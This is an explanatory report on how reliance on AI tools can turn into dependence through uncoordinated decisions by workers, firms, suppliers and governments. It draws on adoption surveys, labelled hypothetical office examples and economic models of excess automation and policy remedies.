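# How dependence on AI tools grows from separate decisions that nobody plans

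## What dependence on AI is, and how it can arise without a plan

A person, an organisation or a whole society depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when losing its AI tools would do it serious and lasting harm, because the other ways of doing the work have decayed or gone. These tools are currently mostly generative systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which produce text, code and images on request. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms actively use AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Such widespread use does not amount to dependence, but it can become dependence through a series of decisions that each make sense on their own.

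An office of ten people might write 100 letters, contracts and reports a week for clients. A few of them start drafting with AI because it saves an hour a day, and soon everyone does. When output rises, managers raise the weekly target to 150. Two junior writers leave, and managers don't replace them because the team is still meeting the target. Two years later, eight people produce 150 documents a week and could not come near that number without AI, although nobody decided that the office should depend on it.

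The case is invented, but its steps have counterparts in real workplaces. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied a US technology company of about 200 employees for eight months. They reported in the Harvard Business Review, as quoted in Disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026), that staff worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. According to ITPro, the company had offered everyone subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. As for the empty posts, AI News reports that British firms expect to make about two-thirds of their AI-related staffing adjustment by hiring more slowly rather than by dismissing people, though this forecast may be wrong. The last step, where nobody can meet the target without AI, has the weakest support. In a survey reported by the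 trade site Allwork.Space (2026), fewer than half of workers thought they could keep their present pace without AI, but only about one in five called keeping up difficult or impossible.

### Reliance, dependence and withdrawal cost

Reliance is regular use of AI for a task that the user could still do another way with only a modest loss. In its first months of using AI, the office relies on it. If the service fails, people go back to typing and finish a little later. Two years later, the office depends on AI. The withdrawal cost distinguishes dependence from reliance. It is what a person, firm or society loses over a stated period if AI becomes unavailable. The period matters because a loss that is trivial over an hour may be ruinous over a month, and over five years it depends mostly on how fast people can rebuild what they had.

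De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) use the words differently in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, a survey of 119 software practitioners. They call it dependence when a tool becomes part of someone's routine because it is useful, which they say people can usually reverse by changing habits. In the terms above, that is reliance. They use "overreliance" for trusting a system beyond its abilities and "addiction" for compulsive use. Dependence as defined above requires neither, since an office that checks every sentence its AI writes may still be unable to write those sentences itself.

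How often people use AI is a poor guide to the withdrawal cost. Suppose a second firm also began with ten people writing 100 documents a week and now produces 150, all from AI drafts. Unlike the office, it refilled its junior posts, and it sets its staff regular writing exercises without AI. If AI vanished, its ten people could still write ten documents each and train newcomers, so the firm would need about three months to recruit its way back to 150. The office's eight people are out of practice and would manage seven or eight documents each. They would have to retrain themselves before they could teach anyone else, so the office would need two years to recover. For simplicity, assume that output stays low until the recruits are ready and then recovers at once.

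| Invented figures | The office | The second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Documents a week with AI | 150 | 150 |
| Documents a week without AI | 60 | 100 |
| Weeks needed to return to 150 | 104 | 13 |
| Documents lost in one working hour | about 2 | about 1 |
| Documents lost in a month | 360 | 200 |
| Documents lost over five years | 9,360 | 650 |

These firms would look the same in a survey of AI use, and an hour's outage would show little difference between them. Over five years, the office loses more than fourteen times as much as the second firm, though the second firm pays two extra salaries every year for its safety.

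In either firm, the fall from 150 documents to 100 is the loss of a good tool, because it removes only what AI had added. The office's further fall from 100 to 60 shows dependence, because it leaves the office producing less than if it had never adopted AI.

Satellite navigation offers real figures for the same split. In *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023), written for the UK government, the consultancy London Economics valued the benefit of satellite signals at £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week, compared with a Britain that had never adopted them. It estimated that a sudden seven-day outage would cost £7.6 billion, about 29 times the weekly benefit. The ratio is rough because the economists counted the losses from ports coming to a standstill but not what ports normally gain from the signals. The contrast between sectors is clearer. Aviation has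 backup instruments and would lose £4 million, about what it gains in an ordinary week, while surveying would lose £526 million, four times its gain for an entire year. Surveying therefore depends on satellites, while aviation only relies on them. The economists also doubted that people could simply go back to paper maps and sextants, because much of the skill and equipment has degraded or disappeared.

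Comparable measurements exist for individual AI users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum drawn at random between $1 and $500. They estimated that the median user would want about $11, while the mean was $124.50. The mean is higher because a minority of users value the tools highly; 12% turned down even $500. These are stated preferences for one month, and the economists warn that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year. The answers also do not distinguish users who would find a task less convenient without AI from those who would be unable to do it, so they cannot by themselves show how many users are dependent. A later round of the survey suggests that growth in use does not necessarily mean growth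 in dependence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value to American users at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

### Dependence on what, and whose

The office might depend on one model, such as a version whose style its clients like. If the supplier retires that version, staff must spend some weeks rewriting their instructions and rechecking the results. The office might also depend on one supplier, whose servers hold its past conversations, stored instructions and links to its files. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies to this case the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 theory that A's power over B grows with B's need for what A controls and shrinks as B gains alternatives. A customer who cannot take an accumulated history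 to another provider has fewer alternatives, and so less bargaining power when the price goes up.

A contract with a second supplier would ease both problems. It would not reduce dependence on AI in general, which becomes apparent only when every tool is unavailable, whether because of a general outage, a ban or a price the office cannot pay. For ordinary consumers, this general dependence may well be the kind that matters most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who used several AI tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, which they took as a possible sign that the tools are easy to substitute for one another.

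Dependence also differs between people and organisations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, describes severe cases in which people in crisis consulted the chatbot compulsively, dismissed other support and showed acute distress about the chatbot being unavailable. An organisation can be dependent even if none of its employees behave this way. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but still find this hard because it has no workable alternative.

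A society can be more dependent on AI than its firms are individually, because a fallback that works for one firm can fail when every firm needs it at once. A firm that loses its AI can hire writers from an agency, but if every firm loses AI on the same morning, the agency will soon run out of writers.

### How separate choices add up

What happened in the office is an example of emergence, in which the parts of a system interact to produce an overall pattern without anyone intending it. The same would happen on a larger scale in an economy of such offices. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of such patterns in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). He observed that how well people adapt to their social environment is different from how satisfactory an environment they create together. The mathematician Elwes quotes the book's warning against guessing people's intentions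 from overall results, or the results from their intentions. So an industry's inability to work without AI is not evidence that anybody wanted it that way, and workers' harmless wish to finish by five o'clock is not evidence that the result will be harmless.

One reason for the gap is that choices have externalities, which are harms or benefits to people other than the one who chooses. The office saves two salaries by leaving its junior posts empty, but some of the loss falls on firms that would have hired those juniors, fully trained, five years later. Spending on backups raises a similar problem. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination*, a study of backups for the precise time signals that data centres and air traffic control use, found signs that the direct incentives to buy such protection fall short of the wider damage from a disruption.

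Competition can leave even the people who make these choices worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by making one choice whatever the others do, yet if all make it, they all end up worse off than if none had. Suppose the office and the second firm compete for the same clients. Each can keep up its unaided skills or switch to full delegation, handing every draft to an AI system and dropping the training. The table shows invented yearly profits for each combination of choices, with the office's profit listed first.

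| | Second firm keeps skills | Second firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Office keeps skills** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Office delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second firm keeps its skills, the office earns 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. If the second firm delegates, the office earns 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping its skills. Delegating earns more in both cases, and the second firm faces the same payoffs, so both delegate and earn 2 when they could have earned 3 by keeping their skills. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, sets up a game with this order of payoffs between users who check AI output when it matters and users who accept it to get through more work. Hila assumes the order rather than measuring it, and the result depends on it. Suppose clients paid enough for dependable work that a firm delegating against a skilled rival earned 2 instead of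 4, and a firm keeping its skills against a delegating rival earned 3 instead of 1. Keeping skills would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

The table describes a single choice, but dependence builds up over time through feedback. Feedback is reinforcing when a change causes more change in the same direction, and balancing when a change sets off forces that oppose it. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) combines both in one mathematical model. Each person has a skill *s* between 0 and 1, which grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI. Unaided work is worth *s*. Work with AI is worth *b* − *cx*, where *b* is the benefit of the tool, *x* is the share of people who use it, and *c* sets the size of the penalty for everyone's work looking alike.

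If *b* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.2, a writer with a skill of 0.9 does better alone, however many others use AI. Suppose a period of low prices then leads this writer to use AI for long enough that the skill falls to 0.4. When prices return to normal, AI is the better option even if everybody uses it, since 0.7 − 0.2 is still 0.5. This is the reinforcing loop, in which using AI erodes skill and the loss of skill makes further use more attractive. A writer with a skill of 0.6 shows the balancing loop, because AI is better than unaided work while few people use it (0.7) and worse once everyone does (0.5). Two people who use AI in the same way today may therefore be in quite different positions, depending on how much skill each has kept.

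A steady state is a condition in which a system stays unless something pushes it away. People may stay in one without being content. Schelling gives the example of a seating arrangement in which nobody moves because nobody alone can do better in one of the free seats, though perhaps nobody likes where they are sitting. In Lambiotte's model, the same conditions can support two steady states, one where everyone works unaided and one where everyone relies on AI. A push past a tipping point moves the population from one to the other, and lock-in can keep it there. The model contains no data, so it cannot show whether real workplaces behave this way.

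### When dependence is a problem

Dependence is not a harm in itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, judge that eliminating electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, yet hardly anyone thinks electrification was a mistake. The risk depends largely on how secure the supply is. Power engineers and regulators work to keep electricity reliable, and they estimate the cost of outages. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) put the cost of a one-hour power cut in Texas at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour, and the grid operator recommended using that figure to set its reliability standard. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* gives a headline value of about £23,000, but the consultancy stresses that the cost varies with the length of the cut, the season,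 the type of customer and whether people get notice. A serious estimate for AI would need the same detail. The office's monthly AI subscription is not backed by any reliability standard.

It also matters whether people can reverse the decision to delegate. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is whether they can do so in practice, regardless of any formal right to. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over make it easier to stop. The long-run danger is that the knowledge needed to go back disappears altogether.

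Dependence can harm people who did not choose it. In the British satellite estimates, an outage slows traffic for every motorist, including those who never use satellite navigation. In the office, the managers who left the junior posts empty have already saved the salaries, and the people who might have filled those posts have gone without the job. If the AI fails, the clients wait for their documents.

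## Who decides to adopt AI, and how far adoption is really unplanned

The evidence suggests that AI adoption is only partly unplanned. Many workers did start using AI on their own initiative, like the staff in the invented office, whose managers then adjusted to the results. But employers, software suppliers and governments have also promoted its use.

### How many people and firms use AI

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that 45% of American workers used generative AI for their job in spring 2026, up from 33% in summer 2024. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* (2026), puts use outside work at 55% of adults aged 18 to 64. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed workers in seven countries in January and February, found that 43% used AI in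 the United States, compared with 32% across six European countries, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain.

Most of this use is light. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 16% of US employees used AI daily in August 2026, and 32% used it at least a few times a week. *Mind the Gap* estimates that Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using AI. Across the seven countries, users most often wanted help writing messages and other communications (55%), looking up facts (51%) and translating or summarising (46%).

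For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 US workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but for no task do more than 70% of the workers who do it use AI. An Equitable Growth column on the same data, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), adds that this share is above 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks.

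The shares for firms are mostly lower. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, nearly three times the share in September 2023. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that American firms with AI most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Only about one in ten of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted for that study replied, though that still gave it about 117,000 responses.

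| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, US, spring 2026 | Workers among about 5,000 adults aged 18–64 | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45% of workers |
| Gallup, US, August 2026 | Random sample of adult employees | Using AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% of employees |
| Census Bureau, US, to May 2026 | Businesses of every size, except farms | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% of firms |
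| Office for National Statistics, UK, June 2026 | Businesses with ten or more employees | Using at least one AI technology | 35% of firms |
| EU survey in *Mind the Gap*, early 2025 | 157,000 firms with ten or more employees | Using any of eight listed technologies | 20% of firms |

### Why surveys of firms and workers disagree

Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 5 employees each and one with 55. Only the large firm uses AI, and 33 of its employees use it themselves. A survey could then correctly report adoption as 10% (the share of firms that use AI), 33% (the share of workers who use it themselves), or 55% (the share of workers whose firm uses it).

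Actual US figures follow this pattern. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025, which found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the labour force worked for firms that used it. The heaviest users are companies with at least 250 employees, which make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce.

The gap between worker and firm adoption rates also depends on how surveys word their questions. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which would leave out an accounts department that uses it for invoices. Bick and colleagues found that five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. With the broader definition, the rate for workers was on average only four percentage points above the rate for firms. A large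 gap is therefore weak evidence that workers are using AI without their employers' knowledge. Allen also doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the gap, because executives now report high rates of AI use.

Bick and colleagues suggest that the 78% Yotzov and colleagues report for the United States may be too high, because the American sample appears to contain too many large firms and because the survey asked executives about their personal use first.

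### How AI gets into an organisation

AI often enters a workplace through its employees. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, analysed 9,410 interviews with German employees from the second half of 2024. Of these employees, 64% used AI at work, counting translation tools and voice assistants, but only about a third of the users said that their employer had introduced their main tool. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought AI subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools. The MIT percentages are rough because they come from interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders.

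Typically, these early users gain an advantage, colleagues copy them, and the employer eventually buys licences and writes rules. The advantage is mostly time. AI users in *Mind the Gap* estimated that a 40-hour week's work would take them about 2.3 hours longer without AI. Stepler (2026) reports in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* that about a third of recent users in a Census Bureau survey estimated that they finished tasks one to two hours faster.

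People can copy a colleague's use of AI only if they can see it. Knowledge workers in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) worried that colleagues would judge them for using AI, and some concealed it. Their worry may be justified. In Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, people rated employees who mentioned using AI lower than those who kept quiet. At companies that celebrate AI, disclosing its use brought almost no suspicion of laziness. Atlassian sells workplace software and has an interest in that finding, but the finding suggests that an employer's approval can lead people to use AI openly, so that colleagues can copy them.

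Employers often buy AI tools before they have a plan for them. In August 2026, 49% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said that it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. When employers formally introduce AI, this seems to affect how much people use it more than how many people use it. In the German survey, 45% of users whose employer had introduced their main tool used AI often or always, compared with 23% of other users. Since dependence comes from heavy, regular use, employers probably contribute more to it than one would guess from the number of people who started using AI on their own.

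According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of US firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function. In some firms, workers use AI although the firm has not formally adopted it, and in others the firm has adopted it but its workers do not use it for their own tasks.

### Unapproved and hidden use

Employees who use AI tools that their employer did not introduce may not be breaking any rule or hiding anything. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including some 32,000 workers, conducted around the end of 2024. Melbourne Business School reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work. According to HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*, 57% worldwide had not been open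 about it, and 44% of Australians had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies.

The true figures may be higher, since people tend to under-report behaviour that might embarrass them. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* cites research in which reports of people's own use were up to 40% lower than reports of other people's use. But people who don't mention their AI use aren't always trying to deceive. Freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) most often disclosed AI use only when clients asked, and some thought it was so common that announcing it would be awkward.

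Surveys by software companies on hidden AI use are hard to reconcile. TechRadar's *Intentionally hide using AI* reports that two-thirds of office workers had secretly used banned tools, whereas Atlassian found that nearly 80% of knowledge workers were entirely open with managers and colleagues about using AI. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) describes a survey of about 2,000 US workers in which the share who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 49% to 33% in a year. Hidden use is clearly common and may be declining, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

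### Pressure from employers, suppliers and governments

Employers influence the decision even when they leave it to their staff. In *Mind the Gap*, employer encouragement was the strongest predictor of AI use. Among workers who had received neither tools nor training, 47% used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if not. Together with differences in the workforce and the mix of firms, encouragement accounts for nearly all of the gap in AI use between the United States and Europe. But the influence may partly run the other way, since firms have more reason to encourage AI when their staff already find it useful.

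Some executives require their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was a basic expectation, and that teams wanting more people must first show why AI could not do the work. It is unclear how common such orders are. In a small survey of 918 US workers by Omni Calculator (2026), 22% said their employer expected them to use its official AI tools, while 42% had approved tools but did not have to use them. About a quarter admitted avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team. Managers' own use of AI has grown. Bick and colleagues found that 72% of Americans in management jobs used generative AI for work in spring 2026, up from 50% a year earlier.

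Suppliers can bring AI to people who did not seek it out. In January 2025 Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its standard consumer Office subscriptions and raised the price, and existing subscribers who did not want Copilot had to switch plans. Statistics Canada (2026) notes that ordinary office software and smartphones make language-processing and voice-recognition tools widely available. Someone who reads the AI-written summary above a list of Google results has used AI without deciding to adopt it, and may not mention it in a survey. For this reason, Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound.

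A few companies also set the terms for very many users. ChatGPT's standard paid plan costs about 20 dollars or euros a month, and both ChatGPT and Gemini have free versions. If OpenAI or Google ended free access, millions of people would have to reconsider their choice at the same time.

Governments have set targets as well. The European Union wants 75% of its firms to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, and in August 2025 China's State Council called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% penetration by the same year. The European target probably had little to do with the recent growth in AI use among European firms. The EU adopted it in 2022, but the share using AI was about 8% in both 2021 and 2023. It rose to 20% by 2025, after chatbots became widely available. Firms can also meet the target with cloud computing alone.

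The decision to use AI for a particular task is therefore mostly decentralised, though some workers have little freedom to refuse. However, a small number of suppliers and executives decide which tools are available, what their default settings are, what they cost and whether using them earns praise. This does not mean that they plan for dependence, since an executive who orders staff to use AI usually wants more output and does not need a workforce that cannot manage without it.

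### What local users know, and what they leave out

There is a serious argument for leaving such decisions to the people who do the work. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because much of the necessary knowledge is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. A writer in the office knows which clients want a standard letter and which would be offended by one, but officials in a ministry do not.

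Predictions of AI use made without local knowledge can be far off. Equitable Growth compares actual use with researchers' estimates of how much of each occupation's work AI could help with. Only 17% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, against a predicted 61%, apparently because they handle sensitive records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers the rate is 49%, roughly double the prediction. But local judgement can also be poor. *Mind the Gap* describes a field experiment in Kenya in which an AI adviser raised the revenues of high-performing entrepreneurs by 15% and reduced those of low performers by 10%. The experimenters attribute the difference to which suggestions the entrepreneurs chose to follow.

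AI may weaken Hayek's case by recording what once only local people knew. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could obtain alone. Apart from a part that is the same under either form of ownership, the manager's incentive to make that effort is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the assets and to 1/6 + α/2 if the managers do. Central ownership is therefore sure to be better when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination would have to raise the return by more than 60% to meet this condition. Headquarters can exploit this advantage once AI can transfer the managers' local knowledge to it, but local ownership is better if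 only the managers can hold that knowledge.

Neither arrangement deals with costs that fall outside the firm. In Hayek's account, people learn what they need to know about others from prices. If paper becomes scarce, the office pays more and uses less, without having to know why. But the office faces no price that reflects what its empty junior posts will cost other firms. Its managers may judge their own letters better than any planner could and still have no reason to count that cost. A headquarters would consider the harm one of its branches does to another, but it has no more reason than the office to consider harm to a competitor.

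## How competition pushes adoption past the point that suits everyone

When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and other firms, including its competitors, lose some sales as a result. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this loss mathematically and conclude that competing firms will automate more of their work than is good for them, even if they can all see it happening. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises this as Marx's "coercive competition", in which each firm does what it must to survive and together they damage the market they all depend on.

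### Why each firm automates too much

In the model, N equal firms sell in one sector, and each has the same number of tasks. A task costs w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves s = w − c. Firms must also reorganise their work around the AI, and they start with the easiest tasks. A firm that has automated a share α of its tasks (its delegation rate) pays kα to integrate the next one, where k measures the friction.

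The person who used to do the task loses the wage w but recovers a fraction η of it from a new job or from benefits. They would have spent a fraction λ of the unrecovered income in the sector, so each automated task reduces the sector's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firm keeps the whole saving because it paid the wage. But the firms share the sector's customers equally, so it bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. With ten firms, rivals bear nine-tenths of the loss.

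A firm keeps automating until integrating the next task costs as much as the firm gains from it, which means kα = s − ℓ/N. Its delegation rate is then (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss ℓ and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two rates, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is zero for a monopolist and widens as the number of firms grows.

Suppose the wage is 100 and AI costs 30, so the saving is 70. If λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3, each automated task reduces the sector's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35. Let k be 100. The table shows gains and losses relative to a sector without AI, averaged over all of a firm's tasks.

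| | Share of tasks automated | Extra profit per task | Workers' lost income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly best for the firms | 35% | 6.1 | 24.5 |
| Two competing firms | 52.5% | 4.6 | 36.8 |
| Ten competing firms | 66.5% | 1.2 | 46.6 |
| Very many firms | 70% | 0 | 49 |

With ten firms, each one saves 46.6 per task, loses 23.3 in sales and spends 22.1 on integration, leaving an extra profit of 1.2. All ten would earn five times that by stopping at 35% adoption, but none of them has a reason to stop there. Integrating the next task would save a firm 70, cost it 35 and reduce its own sales by only 3.5, so it would gain 31.5 by continuing, whatever its rivals do.

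### When integration costs nothing

Without friction, a firm automates either everything or nothing. With the figures above, full automation would then suit all the firms, because each automated task saves 70 and costs the sector only 35. The firms face a prisoner's dilemma when the saving from a task is smaller than the sales the sector loses but larger than one firm's share of that loss.

Suppose AI costs 60 per task, so the saving is 40, and λ is 0.8, so the sector loses 56. Each of two firms bears 28 of that loss for every task either one automates. These are their profits per task compared with no automation, with the first firm's listed first.

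| | Second firm keeps its staff | Second firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm keeps its staff** | 0, 0 | −28, 12 |
| **First firm automates** | 12, −28 | −16, −16 |

Automating earns a firm 12 more whatever the other firm does, yet if both automate, both end up 16 worse off than if neither had. Talking does not help, because each firm would still gain 12 by breaking an agreement not to automate. By contrast, two drivers can agree on which side of the road to use, because neither then gains by breaking the agreement.

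### Why only one of six policies closes the gap

Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies. A firm decides whether to automate one more task based on what it would gain, so a policy must change that gain to change the decision. Their formulas give the following rates for ten firms in the worked example.

| Policy | Firms automate | Jointly best rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
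| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Giving workers all of the profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Agreement among eight of the ten firms | 46.9% on average | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.8 | 69% | 60% |
| Tax of 31.5 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending no matter how much firms automate. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of any profit a firm makes, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the lost sales to the sector, but most of that money goes to rival firms.

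When eight firms agree to automate less, they cut their automation rate to 42%, while the two firms outside the agreement stay at 66.5%. Each member would gain by leaving, and firms cannot easily check how much a rival has automated. Workers cannot solve this problem by bargaining with their own employer either, because the loss the employer ignores falls on other firms.

Retraining narrows the gap from 31.5 percentage points to 9, mainly because it makes more automation acceptable; the firms automate slightly more than before. If displaced workers regained their full income, the gap would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. The finding that retraining cannot solve the problem therefore depends on the assumption that displaced workers will keep losing income, as Falk and Tsoukalas think they consistently have in the past.

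The tax works because it equals ℓ(1 − 1/N), the part of the loss that the firm would otherwise ignore. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. But firms would have good reason to oppose it unless the government returned the money. At a rate of 35%, each would pay 11 per task in tax, while restraint would raise its profit by only about 5, from 1.2 to 6.1, leaving it worse off than with no tax. The government would also need to measure how much each firm automates, and a country acting alone might drive the work abroad.

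US taxes currently push in the opposite direction. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) puts the effective tax rate at 25.5% on labour and 5% on software and equipment. So part of the saving s is a tax advantage that a firm would get even if the machine did the job no more cheaply than a person before tax.

### How much depends on the assumptions

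Real firms differ in size. By the same reasoning, a firm with 60% of a sector's sales would bear 60% of the lost demand and stop at 49%, so the problem should be worst where many small firms compete. So far, though, small firms have been slower to adopt AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan cites Census Bureau figures showing that in May 2026, 20% of US firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. This is only a loose test, because a small firm in a concentrated market may have few rivals. Small firms may also find AI harder to integrate, which the model excludes by giving every firm the same k.

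The assumption of a single sector matters more. When people lose their jobs at an insurance company, most of the lost sales fall on shops, landlords and restaurants, whose losses the insurer has even less reason to consider. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore regard a single sector as a cautious assumption. But the model also leaves out that firms' spending on AI and its integration becomes income for software engineers, electricians and chipmakers, who then spend it.

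In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits in the sector, but this assumption matters little. If they spent half of their profits there, ten firms would automate 63.6% instead of 66.5%, and the jointly best rate would still be 35%. Falling wages would help somewhat more, because workers would be cheaper to keep. At a wage of 80, the firms would automate 47.2%, compared with a jointly best rate of 22%, although the workers who kept their jobs would be poorer.

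A more serious omission concerns prices. Rajan expects firms that can produce more for less to cut prices and sell more, which should create jobs. In the model, total spending depends on workers' income and a fixed sum from elsewhere, so lower prices cannot raise it. Customers may still get more goods for the same money, but Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare misses this benefit. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that better AI is harmful overall.

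The assumption that displaced workers recover only part of their income has better support. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman Sachs research on people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Government figures for everyone who lost a long-held full-time job between 2023 and 2025 show that only about 49% of those who found full-time work again earned as much as before.

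These figures suggest that η is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.3. Of workers aged 25 to 54 who had lost a job they had held for at least three years, 72.9% were working again by January 2026. If η is nearer 0.8, the gap in the worked example is 9 percentage points.

### What US labour data show

If AI were causing a national shortage of customers, unemployment should be rising and spending should be weak, and neither is obvious in the United States. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, although the number of jobs also fell by 6,000 and the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Prices had risen by 3.7% over roughly the past year, which would be surprising if firms in general were short of customers, though many other things affect inflation.

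Layoffs that companies blame on AI are also few. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The government's survey counted 7.4 million displaced workers between 2023 and 2025, or about 200,000 a month. The AI figures also vary widely from month to month. Employers cited AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October.

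Goldman's count could be too high or too low. Companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, as the consultancy Oxford Economics suspected in research described in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But the count leaves out hiring freezes and posts that employers quietly leave empty, and it would not include the invented office. In June, Goldman's modelling gave a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects.

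Spending on AI may be hiding some of the lost demand. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend, and that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level. *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026) models a boom of this kind, in which investment raises demand and inflation before the technology makes firms more productive. Construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, so today's figures cannot show what would happen after the boom.

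If firms were caught in the trap, Falk and Tsoukalas would expect profits to fall alongside mass layoffs. They accept that displacement has not reached the necessary scale, and they present their result as a weakness in the economy, not a description of how it is now. The data fit that modest reading, but they would also fit an economy with no trap.

### Excess automation is not yet dependence

In the model, firms rely on AI more than is good for them, but they don't depend on it, because they can always go back to human workers. If AI vanished, they would hire people at 100 per task, and those people would do the work as well as before. The firms would lose their savings and whatever they had spent on integration, but no skills or procedures.

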